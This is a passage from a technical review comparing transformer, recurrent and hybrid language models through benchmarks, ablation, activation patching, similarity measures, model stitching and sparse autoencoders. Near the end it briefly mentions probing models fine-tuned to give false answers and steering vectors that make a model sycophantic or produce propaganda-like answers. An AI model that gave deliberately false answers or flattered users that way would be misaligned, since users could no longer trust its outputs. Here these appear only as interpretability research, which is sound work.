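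The earlier hybrid combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a linear recurrent layer. It looked as good as a transformer on MMLU, BBH, MATH and the long-text benchmark LongBench, but at a larger scale it was clearly weaker at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. The company designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them, but did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in larger models.

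This account is a reason not to rely on standard benchmarks, but it does not show that recurrence causes poor reasoning. The post gives no scores for the deficit, so outsiders cannot judge its size or check whether training or software caused it. MiniMax also lists practical obstacles, including sensitivity to low precision and poor support for reusing shared text. These obstacles could justify using full attention in a commercial product even if a hybrid could reason equally well.

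*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares full attention with a different kind of hybrid, in which some layers use full attention and others sliding-window attention. The hybrid matched full attention on MMLU (85.6 against 85.5) and MATH (60.3 for both). On a RULER task that involves finding the most common words in a text, both scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the hybrid scored 72 and the full-attention model 90. After fine-tuning, the hybrid was better on some shorter agent tasks and worse on most long ones.

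These results support the claim that standard benchmarks can miss a large difference, but they do not involve recurrent layers. The company also made its sliding-window models by further training a model that had started with full attention. It reports that important attention patterns had formed early and that later training hardly changed them, so the models might have done better if they had used sliding windows from the start.

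*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, found that hybrids of sliding-window and full attention matched or beat full attention alone when they had a learned term that lets a token give little or no attention to the others. MiniMax had tried a related change, adding special tokens to absorb spare attention, but its hybrids still did worse than full attention.

Several developers have kept recurrent layers. Qwen uses Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5, and Moonshot AI uses a related layer in Kimi Linear, which according to Interconnects was a smaller release than its flagship, Kimi K2. NVIDIA has used Mamba-2 hybrids in successive models, up to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). These layers differ from MiniMax's Lightning Attention, which, unlike Gated DeltaNet, cannot overwrite a stored association. A weakness in one hybrid therefore may not appear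 in another.

NVIDIA's choice of hybrids does not show that they reason as well as transformers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) stresses speed, since Mamba-2 layers need constant memory during generation. In NVIDIA's test with 8,000 tokens of input and 16,000 of output, Nemotron 3 Nano was 3.3 times as fast as Qwen3-30B-A3B. A developer might reasonably accept slightly worse reasoning for that speed. MiniMax also sees efficiency as the main reason to replace full attention, so the companies may differ mainly in which tasks they care about and how well their software runs.

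MiniMax also did not give up on more efficient attention. On the day of MiniMax's post, tscholak (2025), whose team builds hybrids, published *Trouble in LA LA Land*, which objects to the conclusion that efficient attention was dead and argues that MiniMax had not said this. VentureBeat later reported that MiniMax planned a new sparse attention mechanism for its next model, M3.

### Invented facts and misleading text

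Architecture might also affect a model's dispositions, such as how readily it invents facts, agrees with a user's mistaken view (sycophancy) or refuses a request. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues that invented facts are intrinsic to the transformer. If the transformer's attention mechanism were the main cause, models that replace it should invent fewer facts.

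*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared five pairs of Pythia transformers and Mamba models. The models in each pair were similar in size and shared a tokenizer and training text, but their training settings differed. On 200 difficult factual questions, the largest Pythia and Mamba models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, got three right apiece. Mamba gave a wrong fact in 195 cases and Pythia in 187, mainly because Pythia more often declined to answer or produced unusable text. Replacing attention did not reduce invented facts here, but the questions were so hard that the test could have missed a modest effect.

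A second experiment did find a difference. Sadi and colleagues placed a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, in a text of 9 or 31 lines and asked the models to answer only from the text. The largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood in 98 per cent of cases and the largest Mamba model in 85 per cent. At 1.4 billion parameters, Pythia repeated it in 97 per cent of cases and Mamba in 28 per cent. The gap remained when the analysis included only facts that both models had recalled correctly without the text.

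Sadi and colleagues suggest that Mamba weighs the text against what it learned in training. Weaker in-context recall could produce the same result, since a model that cannot retrieve the false statement from the text has to answer from its training. The largest Mamba model repeated the falsehood 94 per cent of the time in the short texts and 76 per cent in the long ones. Within the long texts, the rate was 87 per cent when the statement came last and 63 per cent when it came in the middle. A general tendency to favour what it learned in training would not obviously depend on length and position in this way.

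Weak recall does not easily explain why the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model repeated the falsehood in only 26 per cent of the short texts. To check that the models could read the planted statements, Sadi and colleagues also planted true statements about facts the models had not learned. With the long texts, the largest Mamba model answered correctly in seven of eight cases. Eight cases are too few to rule out weaker recall, and the check did not test statements that conflict with what the model has learned.

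This resistance makes a model more accurate when the text is false, but less accurate when the text correctly updates an outdated fact. The instruction was to answer from the text, so by that standard Mamba did worse.

These were all base models, so the results are weak evidence about sycophancy or refusal in chat models. No published study appears to compare either behaviour in matched recurrent or hybrid chat models, and Merrill and colleagues say they did not consider the safety implications of changing the architecture. Released chat models are a poor substitute for matched ones because developers train refusals directly. For example, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on unsafe prompts with suitable refusals, and paired prompts about self-harm with templates that encourage using helplines. A difference in refusals between that model and a Qwen transformer could come entirely from such examples.

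Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would be a better starting point. Both have openly released chat versions trained on the same instruction and preference data, so evaluators could run existing sycophancy and refusal tests on them without new training. Evaluators should vary where the user states an opinion. In most chats the opinion comes shortly before the answer, where Mamba was most likely to repeat the planted falsehood, so a difference found with long documents might not appear there.

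### Closed models

Outsiders often do not know the architecture of the leading closed models they test. In his post on Olmo Hybrid, Lambert puts the chance that at least one of three leading closed models is recurrent at about 50 per cent, and calls this "a total guess". On that estimate, an evaluator who labelled all three as transformers could easily be wrong about at least one. If the three were equally likely to be recurrent and their developers chose independently, each would have about a 21 per cent chance of being recurrent, since $1-0.79^3\approx0.5$.

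Testers cannot reliably infer a closed model's architecture from its behaviour. A model that misses a detail from a long document may have a recurrent state, but it may also use sliding-window attention, or the service may have shortened the document first. The provider can also change the numerical precision or the hidden instructions without notice. Tests of a closed model can show how well the service performs on a given date, but testers cannot attribute that performance to attention, recurrence or experts unless the developer discloses the design.

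## Which internal parts produce the score gaps

With an open model, researchers can change the network to find out where a score gap comes from. In an ablation, they switch off one component, usually by setting its output to zero, and see which scores fall. The rest of the model still runs because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If recall drops and other scores stay the same, the component probably matters for recall in particular.

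Bick and colleagues used ablation to investigate why recurrent models do badly on letter-format MMLU. They traced the problem to a few heads, the parallel units that make up an attention or recurrent layer. Llama-3.1-8B, the transformer they started with, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and each head has its own queries.

### Two heads and one exam question

They first removed Llama's layers one at a time from the end. MMLU accuracy stayed fairly level until 18 layers were left, then collapsed when they removed one more. With those 18 layers in place, they could switch off all but one head in each of the last two and still get a high score. They call the two remaining heads a gather head and an aggregate head.

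In the question about the central node of a wireless network, the prompt puts each option on its own line, from "A. WPA" to "D. Access Port", and ends with "Answer:". At the line break after "B. Access Point", the gather head attends to the tokens of that option and condenses them into the line break's vector. It does the same for the other three options. In the next layer, the aggregate head compares the last token of the prompt with the four line breaks. It gives the most weight to the second line break, and the information it copies from there leads the model to answer B.

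With both heads, the pruned model scored 66.3 per cent on MMLU. Removing the gather head cut this to 24.4 per cent and removing the aggregate head cut it to 25.6, both about the level of guessing. Bick and colleagues also tested the model on six "knowledge tasks", such as ARC and HellaSwag, which score full answer texts. Its average on these stayed at about 39 per cent in all three cases.

The steady 39 is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the six tests have only two options, so guessing would average about 33 per cent and the score had little room to fall. The complete Llama model is a better check because it averages 68.5. Bick and colleagues switched off 20 of its heads that mattered for looking up entries in a random dictionary. Its knowledge average fell by less than 4 points, but its score fell from 68.1 to 38.1 on MMLU, from 45.1 to 29.2 on the BBH reasoning puzzles and from 27.3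 to 9.4 on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

A letter-format score therefore depends on knowledge and retrieval together. Suppose a model can identify the right option on a share $k$ of the questions, its heads deliver the right letter in a share $r$ of those cases, and it guesses otherwise. Its accuracy is then

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac34\,k\,r$$

A model with $k=0.55$ and $r=0.1$ scores 29 per cent on MMLU, the same as a model with $k=0.055$ and $r=1$. The first has as much knowledge as the pruned Llama but can rarely give the letter of the answer, and the second has almost no knowledge.

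Bick and colleagues also conclude that MMLU requires little knowledge, because the pruned model did well on it and badly on the knowledge tasks. This does not follow, since a model can hardly answer two-thirds of the exam questions in 57 subjects without knowing something about them. Removing the last 14 layers may instead have damaged the model's ability to assign sensible probabilities to whole phrases, which it needs for the knowledge tasks but not for answering MMLU questions with a single letter.

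Turning off the same 20 heads lowered Llama's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions much more in a conversational version than when the evaluator scored full answer texts. Accuracy fell from 84.3 to 49.3 per cent in the conversational version, compared with a fall from 54.9 to 47.3 per cent with full-answer scoring.

It is less certain that the pair of heads found on MMLU also does general lookup. Removing the aggregate head lowered the complete model's accuracy on a 20-entry dictionary from 85.6 to 62 per cent, but neither head is in the paper's ranking of the 50 heads that matter most for a dictionary of that size. Either the two dictionary tests differed in some detail or one of the results is wrong.

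### The same search in recurrent models

Bick and colleagues repeated the search in two models without attention, Falcon Mamba and Llamba. Falcon Mamba was trained independently of Llama. Llamba, a Mamba-2 model, was distilled from Llama-3.1-8B, meaning its developers trained it to imitate Llama's layers and outputs. The table gives the pruned models' MMLU accuracy in per cent. For Falcon Mamba, the units are single channels, and each layer has 8,192 of them.

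| Model | Gather and aggregate units kept | Both kinds | Aggregate only | Gather only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 and 1 | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 1 and 2 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | 4 and 4 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

In all three models, most of the score depends on a tiny share of the units in two layers. To check that these units work as described, Bick and colleagues restricted the gather units to tokens within one option and the aggregate units to the line breaks, and accuracy did not drop. They conclude that transformers and recurrent models arrive at the same mechanism.

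Falcon Mamba is much better evidence for this than Llamba. Llamba was trained to copy Llama, so its gather and aggregate heads would be expected to sit in the same two layers as Llama's, and they do. That leaves Falcon Mamba as the only independently trained recurrent model. The recurrent models also depend less on these units, since removing one kind lowers accuracy a lot but not to guessing level.

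Unrolling the state-space update allows recurrent heads to be compared with attention heads. The product $C_tA_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{j+1}B_j$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$, like $\alpha_{tj}$ in attention. These weights are smoother than attention weights. The aggregate heads favour the line breaks but also give weight to neighbouring tokens, which adds noise. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the compressed state. Attention also has an exponential that concentrates the weights on the best matches. If four line breaks have match scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the softmax gives the best one 95 per cent of the weight. Weights proportional to the scores would give it 63 per cent.

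Many weaker heads together could make up for this. When Bick and colleagues switched off 20 heads in the complete Llamba-8B, its MMLU score fell by only 1.7 points, compared with 30 in Llama. They take this as a sign that many heads share the work. But the dictionary ranking they used to find retrieval heads lists none of the three heads that the pruned Llamba's MMLU score depended on, so the experiment may have left the important heads on.

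Replacing heads gives more direct evidence. Bick and colleagues built a version of Llamba by training each layer separately to imitate the corresponding Llama layer, without then training the whole model. It scored 64 per cent on the knowledge tasks, against Llama's 69, but only 33 on MMLU, against 67. They then replaced its layers with Llama's, one at a time. Most replacements left the MMLU score unchanged or lowered it, but replacing the layer with the aggregate head raised it to 50. Replacing only that head raised it to 44, and also replacing a second head in the same layer raised it to 50.

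Two attention heads recovered half of a 34-point gap. They worked without further training because the layers around them had learned to reproduce Llama's vectors, so the result doesn't show that a single attention head would help an independently trained model as much. Nor does it show that recurrent heads can't do the task, since the normally trained Llamba-8B scores 60.7 on MMLU without attention.

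*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) applies this finding to model design. It keeps only a transformer's gather and aggregate heads and replaces the others with recurrent ones. The resulting hybrids had far fewer attention heads than earlier distilled hybrids and comparable accuracy. A small number of recurrent heads still affected retrieval.

### Do recurrent models retrieve differently?

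Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, reached a different conclusion with small models trained on associative recall. (A different Arora led *Zoology*.) In the prompt "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3. They replaced the first C with another key, so the model could no longer answer. Then they copied one vector from the intact prompt into the input of the second layer and checked whether the model answered 3 again.

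The position where copying a vector restores the answer shows how the model finds it. If it is the position of the 3, the first layer had stored "comes after C" there for the second layer to find, which is induction. If it is the position of the final C, the first layer had already fetched the answer. The table gives the probability, in per cent, of the correct answer for models with vectors of 256 numbers.

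| Model | Intact prompt | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

The attention and Based models used induction, while Mamba and DeltaNet retrieved the answer directly within one layer. Bick and colleagues reply that the results conflict because these are shallow models trained on an artificial task, while their own are pretrained language models tested on ordinary benchmarks.

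Later experiments in the same study by Arora and colleagues narrow the disagreement. They found that the short convolution in Mamba's first layer usually carries information about a key and its value to the next key, where the state-space part can retrieve it. They count this as induction too, because association and retrieval are still separate steps. They also tested a task in which a generated grammar links each key to its value, often with other tokens in between. Without its short convolution, Mamba failed at ordinary associative recall but learned the grammar task with two-layer induction, much as attention does.

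One architecture can therefore learn different mechanisms depending on the task and its other components. This supports the reply about training set-ups, but nobody has confirmed it by running the same test on both kinds of model. Arora and colleagues suggest that the result without convolutions may explain the two-layer mechanism in pretrained Mamba, but Falcon Mamba does have short convolutions. A simpler explanation may be that exam answers are often longer than the four or so tokens a convolution covers, so a separate layer has to gather their tokens.

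### Switching off half of a hybrid

An evaluator can remove all the attention or all the recurrence from a hybrid and compare how far its scores fall. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed attention from two RecurrentGemma models and from Jamba, a mixture-of-experts hybrid. All three then failed completely to find a sentence hidden in a long text, and repeating the prompt did not help. Jamba lost about 42 points on MMLU but only 6.6 on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks. Michalak and Abreu conclude that only attention performs retrieval.

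Bick and colleagues found a similar division in the hybrid Zamba2-7B. They stopped nine attention heads from reading earlier tokens at the end of the prompt and left every recurrent layer intact. MMLU fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, while the knowledge average stayed at about 70.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each half in turn from two small hybrids. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers, while every block of Falcon-H1-0.5B contains both Mamba-2 and attention. Either removal took MMLU to about guessing level in both models. Perplexity on Wikipedia text differed much more:

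| Model | Complete | Without attention | Without recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 625 | 268,337 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 17.7 | 295 |

Borobia and colleagues infer that the recurrent parts contribute most to predicting the next token. The evidence from Qwen is weak, because removing recurrence deletes 18 layers, including their feed-forward parts, while removing attention deletes only 6. Removing the same number of random layers also lowered benchmark accuracy about as much. Average accuracy over five tests was 20.2 per cent without the recurrent layers and 19.9 per cent without 18 random ones. It was 21.0 per cent without the attention layers and 20.6 per cent without 6 random ones.

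Perplexity was 625 without attention, compared with an average of 350 in four of the five trials that removed 6 random layers. The fifth trial removed the model's first layer and reached 204,370. It raised the average for all five to 41,154, which makes removing attention look comparatively harmless. The first layer is recurrent, so removing all the recurrence also removes that layer. Falcon-H1 gives a fairer comparison, because it has equal numbers of attention and recurrent parts and keeps its feed-forward layers. Removing recurrence did more harm there too, and the first recurrent layer was the most damaging single one to remove.

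Removing a component can disrupt more than its own function. Michalak and Abreu note that every later layer then works on vectors it would not normally receive. A drop in score may mean that the component did the task, that it prepared something the task needs, or that the model no longer works properly.

### Swapping instead of removing

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) show in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that ablation can mislead in both directions. They gave the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight entries, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one value. Switching off the recurrent parts of the first three layers cut accuracy from 100 to 1 per cent, even though every attention layer was intact. The reasoning that assigns retrieval to attention alone would assign it to these three layers instead. But the removal also badly damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text. When they replaced the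 three layers as a whole with a simple linear map that treats each token separately, retrieval returned to 100 per cent, so the layers had only been passing on the identity of each token.

Another block of three recurrent layers normally determines which entry the next attention layer looks up. Ablation hides this role, because later attention layers still find the answer without the block and accuracy stays at 100 per cent. Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts with the same dictionary and different questions, and copied the block's output at the last token from the first prompt into the second. In 99 per cent of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question.

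Swapping in this way keeps the model closer to normal operation, since the model produced each inserted vector on a similar prompt. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, used it on two-step questions. In one story the ball belongs to Alice, who is in the office, and the question is where the ball is. In another, Alice is in the garden and the question is about a pen. If copying the last token's vector from the first story into the second moves the model towards "garden", the vector carried "Alice". If the model moves towards "office", the vector already carried the first story's answer.

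In hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, the recurrent layers carried the name forward and the attention layers did most of the conversion from name to place. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, attention layers accounted for 95 per cent of that conversion on one task and 86 per cent on another, although they make up only 4 of the 28 layers that mix information between tokens.

Recurrent layers also contributed to retrieval in some hybrids. Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the matching answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Neither architecture nor training explained which hybrids showed this effect. There may be other retrieval mechanisms as well, because *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) could not assign nearly half of the predictions in RecurrentGemma and Granite hybrids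 to any of the three it studied.

Models within one family also differ in how much they depend on particular layers. In two larger Qwen3.5 models, Zeng and colleagues removed the recurrent blocks that direct the lookup. The dense model, with 27 billion parameters, still answered every question correctly, while the mixture-of-experts model, with 35 billion total and 3 billion active, fell to 34 per cent. The experts may not explain the difference, because the dense model also has more layers (64 against 40), including more attention layers that could recover the answer.

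## Measuring similarity of internal representations

Ablation and swapping show what a component does within one model. Researchers can also compare whole models by checking whether they turn the same text into similar vectors. If a recurrent model and a transformer do, findings about one are more likely to hold for the other, and a gap between their scores is more likely to come from a few components than from a difference in how they represent language.

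Comparing the vectors entry by entry would be meaningless, because the fifth entry of one model's residual stream has no particular connection with the fifth entry of another's, even if the models differ only in their random seed. Models also differ in width (the length of the vectors) and depth. Mamba-130M has 24 layers and the similar-sized transformer Pythia-160M has 12, because one Mamba block combines the roles of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer.

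### What can be lined up

The residual stream is the natural place to compare models, since every architecture has one vector per token after each layer. If two models share a tokenizer, their vectors for the same text can be paired token by token, but otherwise the researcher first has to match up the stretches of text that their tokens cover.

Only recurrent and hybrid models have a recurrent state, and attention has no fixed-size counterpart to compare it with.

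Expert outputs are even harder to compare, because an expert produces an output only for the tokens that the router sends to it. If a layer uses 6 of 128 experts per token and spreads the work evenly, each expert processes about 48 of 1,024 tokens. If two such models route tokens independently, an expert in one and an expert in the other would have only about two tokens in common. The combined output of the whole layer is easier to compare because it exists for every token.

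### Centred kernel alignment

The most widely used measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' vectors for the same $n$ inputs, one input per row, with each column shifted to an average of zero. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

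where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value lies between 0 and 1. It is high if inputs that resemble each other in one model also do so in the other, and the two models may have different widths.

The table shows a model $X$ with two-number vectors for four inputs, and three models to compare with it.

| Input | $X$ | Rotated copy | First number only | Stretched copy |
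|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | −1 | (−10, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, −1) |
| CKA with $X$ | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

For the third model, $Y^{\top}X$ is $(2, 0)$, with a squared norm of 4. The norms in the denominator are $\sqrt8$ and 2, so CKA is $4/(2\sqrt8)$, or 0.71.

Rotating, reflecting or shifting all the vectors leaves CKA unchanged, as does multiplying them all by the same number, but stretching a single direction changes it. The stretched copy contains all the information in $X$, and a simple linear map would recover $X$ from it, yet it scores about the same as the model that has lost half the information. A low CKA therefore does not show that two models store different information.

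A high CKA can also mislead. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that the numerator stays well above zero even for unrelated vectors when the vectors are wide and there are few inputs. For random vectors of width $d$ and $n$ inputs, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. For an expert that has processed only 48 tokens, it would be 0.99 at a width of 4,096. Real activations usually vary in fewer directions than their width allows, which lowers these figures, but a model can still look more similar than a narrower one just because it is wider.

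Searching for the best-matching layers adds a second bias, because the more pairs a researcher tries, the higher the best score tends to be by chance. Comparing Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M involves 288 pairs of layers, while comparing it with another Pythia of the same size involves 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct both biases by shuffling one model's inputs, so that its vector for one text is paired with the other model's vector for a different text. They repeat the whole search over layers on the shuffled data, typically 200 times, and set a threshold $\tau$ that only 5 per cent of the resulting scores exceed. The corrected score is $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, where $s$ is the raw score, or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25.

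### Shared neighbours and the convergence debate

Another measure ignores distances and looks only at which inputs are close together. For each input, the researcher finds its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and calculates the share that both lists contain:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

If two models' lists of ten nearest neighbours share three inputs on average, the overlap is 0.3. Unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs, whatever the models' width. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

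Neighbour overlap became prominent through *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that capable models converge on one shared representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input. Their evidence included growing overlap between language models given captions and vision models given the matching pictures. If they are right, the choice between attention and recurrence should affect a model's representations less as models improve.

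Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 204 pairs of language and vision models. Correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on overall geometry. This weakens later work based on CKA more than the original proposal, because Huh and colleagues had found only a "very weak trend" with CKA (quoted in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, 2026).

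Neighbour overlap depends heavily on the number of inputs in the collection. Using ten neighbours, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found an overlap of 0.135 between a vision model and a language model with 1,024 candidates and 0.008 with 15 million. If a small collection contains only one other car, both models may pick it, but in a large collection the vision model can pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. They conclude that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but not on detail. Overlap between models of the same kind remained stable as the collection grew, which makes the measure more promising for comparing two language models.

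You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, question whether the agreement is only local. For each model, they connected all the inputs using the set of links with the smallest total length, then counted the links that two models shared. This agreement on overall structure also generally grew with capability. It weakened when they required link lengths to match as well, but their requirement was strict. At the setting they call moderate, a link 5 per cent longer in one model than in the other earns less than 1 per cent of full credit.

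*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) orders such criteria and asks under which training conditions independent runs would reliably agree on each. The debate is so far of limited use for comparing architectures because it mostly concerns pictures and text. The language models that Gröger and colleagues tested were all transformers.

### Stitching a transformer to a recurrent model

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's vectors. The researcher runs the first layers of model A, converts the resulting vectors with a small trained map, and feeds them into the later layers of model B. If the combined model still works, the converted vectors contain the information that B's later layers require.

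Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, did this with a recurrent RWKV model and a Pythia transformer of about seven billion parameters each. Both stayed frozen, so only the converter learned. It has an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$ for each model, and the encoders map both models' vectors $x$ into a shared space as $z$. Training minimised

$$\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\|x_m-D_m(z_m+\xi_m)\|^2\;+\;\|z_A-z_B\|^2$$

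The sum over the two models makes each model's vectors recoverable from the shared space, and the last term pulls the two encodings of the same token together. The noise $\xi$ discourages the encoders from giving every token nearly the same encoding, which would also satisfy the last term.

The encodings correlated at 0.965, but 65 per cent of their squared length came from a component that was identical for every token. That component alone would have produced a correlation of 0.65 between otherwise unrelated encodings. After subtracting it, Kotama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90.

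The converter recovered 56 per cent of the variance in Pythia's vectors from RWKV's encoding, and 59 per cent of the variance in RWKV's vectors from Pythia's encoding. When it used each model's own encoding, it still recovered only 71 per cent for Pythia and 70 per cent for RWKV, so much of the loss came from the converter rather than from a difference between the models. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, recovery across models was worse than always guessing the average vector.

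For the same models, the measured similarity depended heavily on the choice of measure. Linear CKA between their unconverted vectors was only about 0.05 for layers at the same depth and 0.03 for other pairs, yet a linear map fitted on one set of tokens predicted about half the variance on another set. A few directions with a very large spread could explain both results, as in the stretched example above, but Kotama and colleagues did not test this. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) makes the same distinction for models of astronomical images by comparing neighbours before and after a learned linear map.

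The combined models answered science questions well above chance, but recovering the vectors better did not always make the answers more accurate. The table gives the percentage of variance recovered at the join and the percentage of ARC-Easy questions answered correctly. Pythia alone scores 65.3% on ARC-Easy, and RWKV alone scores 61.8%.

| Layers run by the first model (of 32) | RWKV first, variance | RWKV first, accuracy | Pythia first, variance | Pythia first, accuracy |
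|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 55.2 | 62.2 |
| 9 | 55.5 | 59.0 | 51.7 | 57.3 |
| 17 | 57.5 | 48.6 | 60.4 | 57.5 |
| 25 | 56.7 | 47.0 | 60.8 | 59.6 |

With RWKV first, the variance recovered hardly changes from row to row, while accuracy drops by nearly 13 points. Variance gives the most weight to the directions with the largest spread, but the later layers may depend on directions with less spread.

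The best result, with five Pythia layers first, is also weak evidence of deep similarity. After five layers, a vector may contain little more than the identity of its token and a few neighbours, and RWKV's 27 layers can do the remaining processing. The same combination had a perplexity of 45 on Wikipedia text, against 11 for RWKV alone. Part of this gap comes from training the converter only on instruction-style text, since a linear map fitted on Wikipedia text reduced the perplexity to 22.

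Kotama and colleagues chose favourable conditions by using models with the same tokenizer, width, depth and pretraining text. They did not stitch two transformers together as a baseline, so it is unclear whether 56 to 59 per cent is low or high. They also cite work in which stitching succeeded between models of pictures and models of birdsong, so a working stitch alone does not prove that two models represent the same things. Their own stitch worked with a plain linear map, which suggests that its success was not due only to a powerful converter.

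### Matching features one by one

CKA and stitching treat a vector as a whole. A sparse autoencoder breaks it into parts by learning a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, called features, and rewriting each vector as a sum of a few of them:

$$x\approx\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(x)\ge0,\ \text{mostly }0$$

A feature might be active only on opening brackets, or on return statements in code. The method works on any residual stream, whatever kind of layer produced it.

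Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which share a tokenizer and training text. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features after every layer of both models and recorded the features' activity on one million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it. The table gives the average of these best correlations, with two reference comparisons.

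| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Even a model compared with itself doesn't match perfectly, because the autoencoders vary between training runs. Changing the seed lowered the average similarity by 0.05, and changing the architecture as well lowered it by only another 0.02. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no match between Pythia and Mamba. Matching features tended to appear at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's sixth layer usually matched one around Mamba's twelfth.

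The gap of 0.02 may understate the effect of architecture. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba but only 295,000 in the other Pythia seed. The best matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single token, while complex features usually correlated at 0.3 to 0.8. To allow for complexity, Wang and colleagues subtract each feature's score in the other Pythia seed from its score in Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60 per cent of features, but 90 per cent of the differences fell between −0.22 and 0.14, so some were much larger than the average in both directions.

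They repeated the experiment on RWKV-169M and found slightly lower correlations. They do not conclude that RWKV is less like a transformer, because the training of the autoencoders could also explain the difference.

Wang and colleagues also compared how the models continue a repeated pair, predicting B at the end of "A B … A". In Mamba, replacing the state of layer 17 with one from a text containing a different B reduced the prediction of B far more than replacing any other layer's state. A short convolution had combined A and B, and information about both entered the state at the token after B, whereas a transformer stores it at B. Wang and colleagues consider the two mechanisms the same algorithm, with the storage shifted by one token. This shift agrees with the later finding that Mamba's convolution usually carries a key and its value to the next key. The comparison is qualitative and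 covers one small Mamba model.

### Moving tools between architectures

That one-token shift shows how an interpretability method can fail on a new architecture. A researcher who looked for B's information at B's own position in layer 17 would miss it because it appears one token later.

Most methods seem to need little adjustment for recurrent models. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried three on recurrent models including Mamba and RWKV. They steered a model's output by adding a vector to its activations, read provisional predictions from the middle layers, and looked for correct answers inside models fine-tuned to give false ones. Most of these methods worked, and using the recurrent state improved some of them. All three use activations rather than attention weights, which may be why they transfer.

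A crosscoder, a newer tool for finding differences between models, is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one dictionary. It tends to favour shared features, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model alone. In a test with known concepts, this change found more of the concepts exclusive to one model, but usually with more false positives.

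Researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen3 model trained by DeepSeek. Strengthening one Qwen feature produced propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it produced more truthful ones. A feature in GPT-OSS controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference between the models that the researchers had not known about. They also took a vector that makes Llama sycophantic and translated it into Qwen's coordinates, where it had a similar effect.

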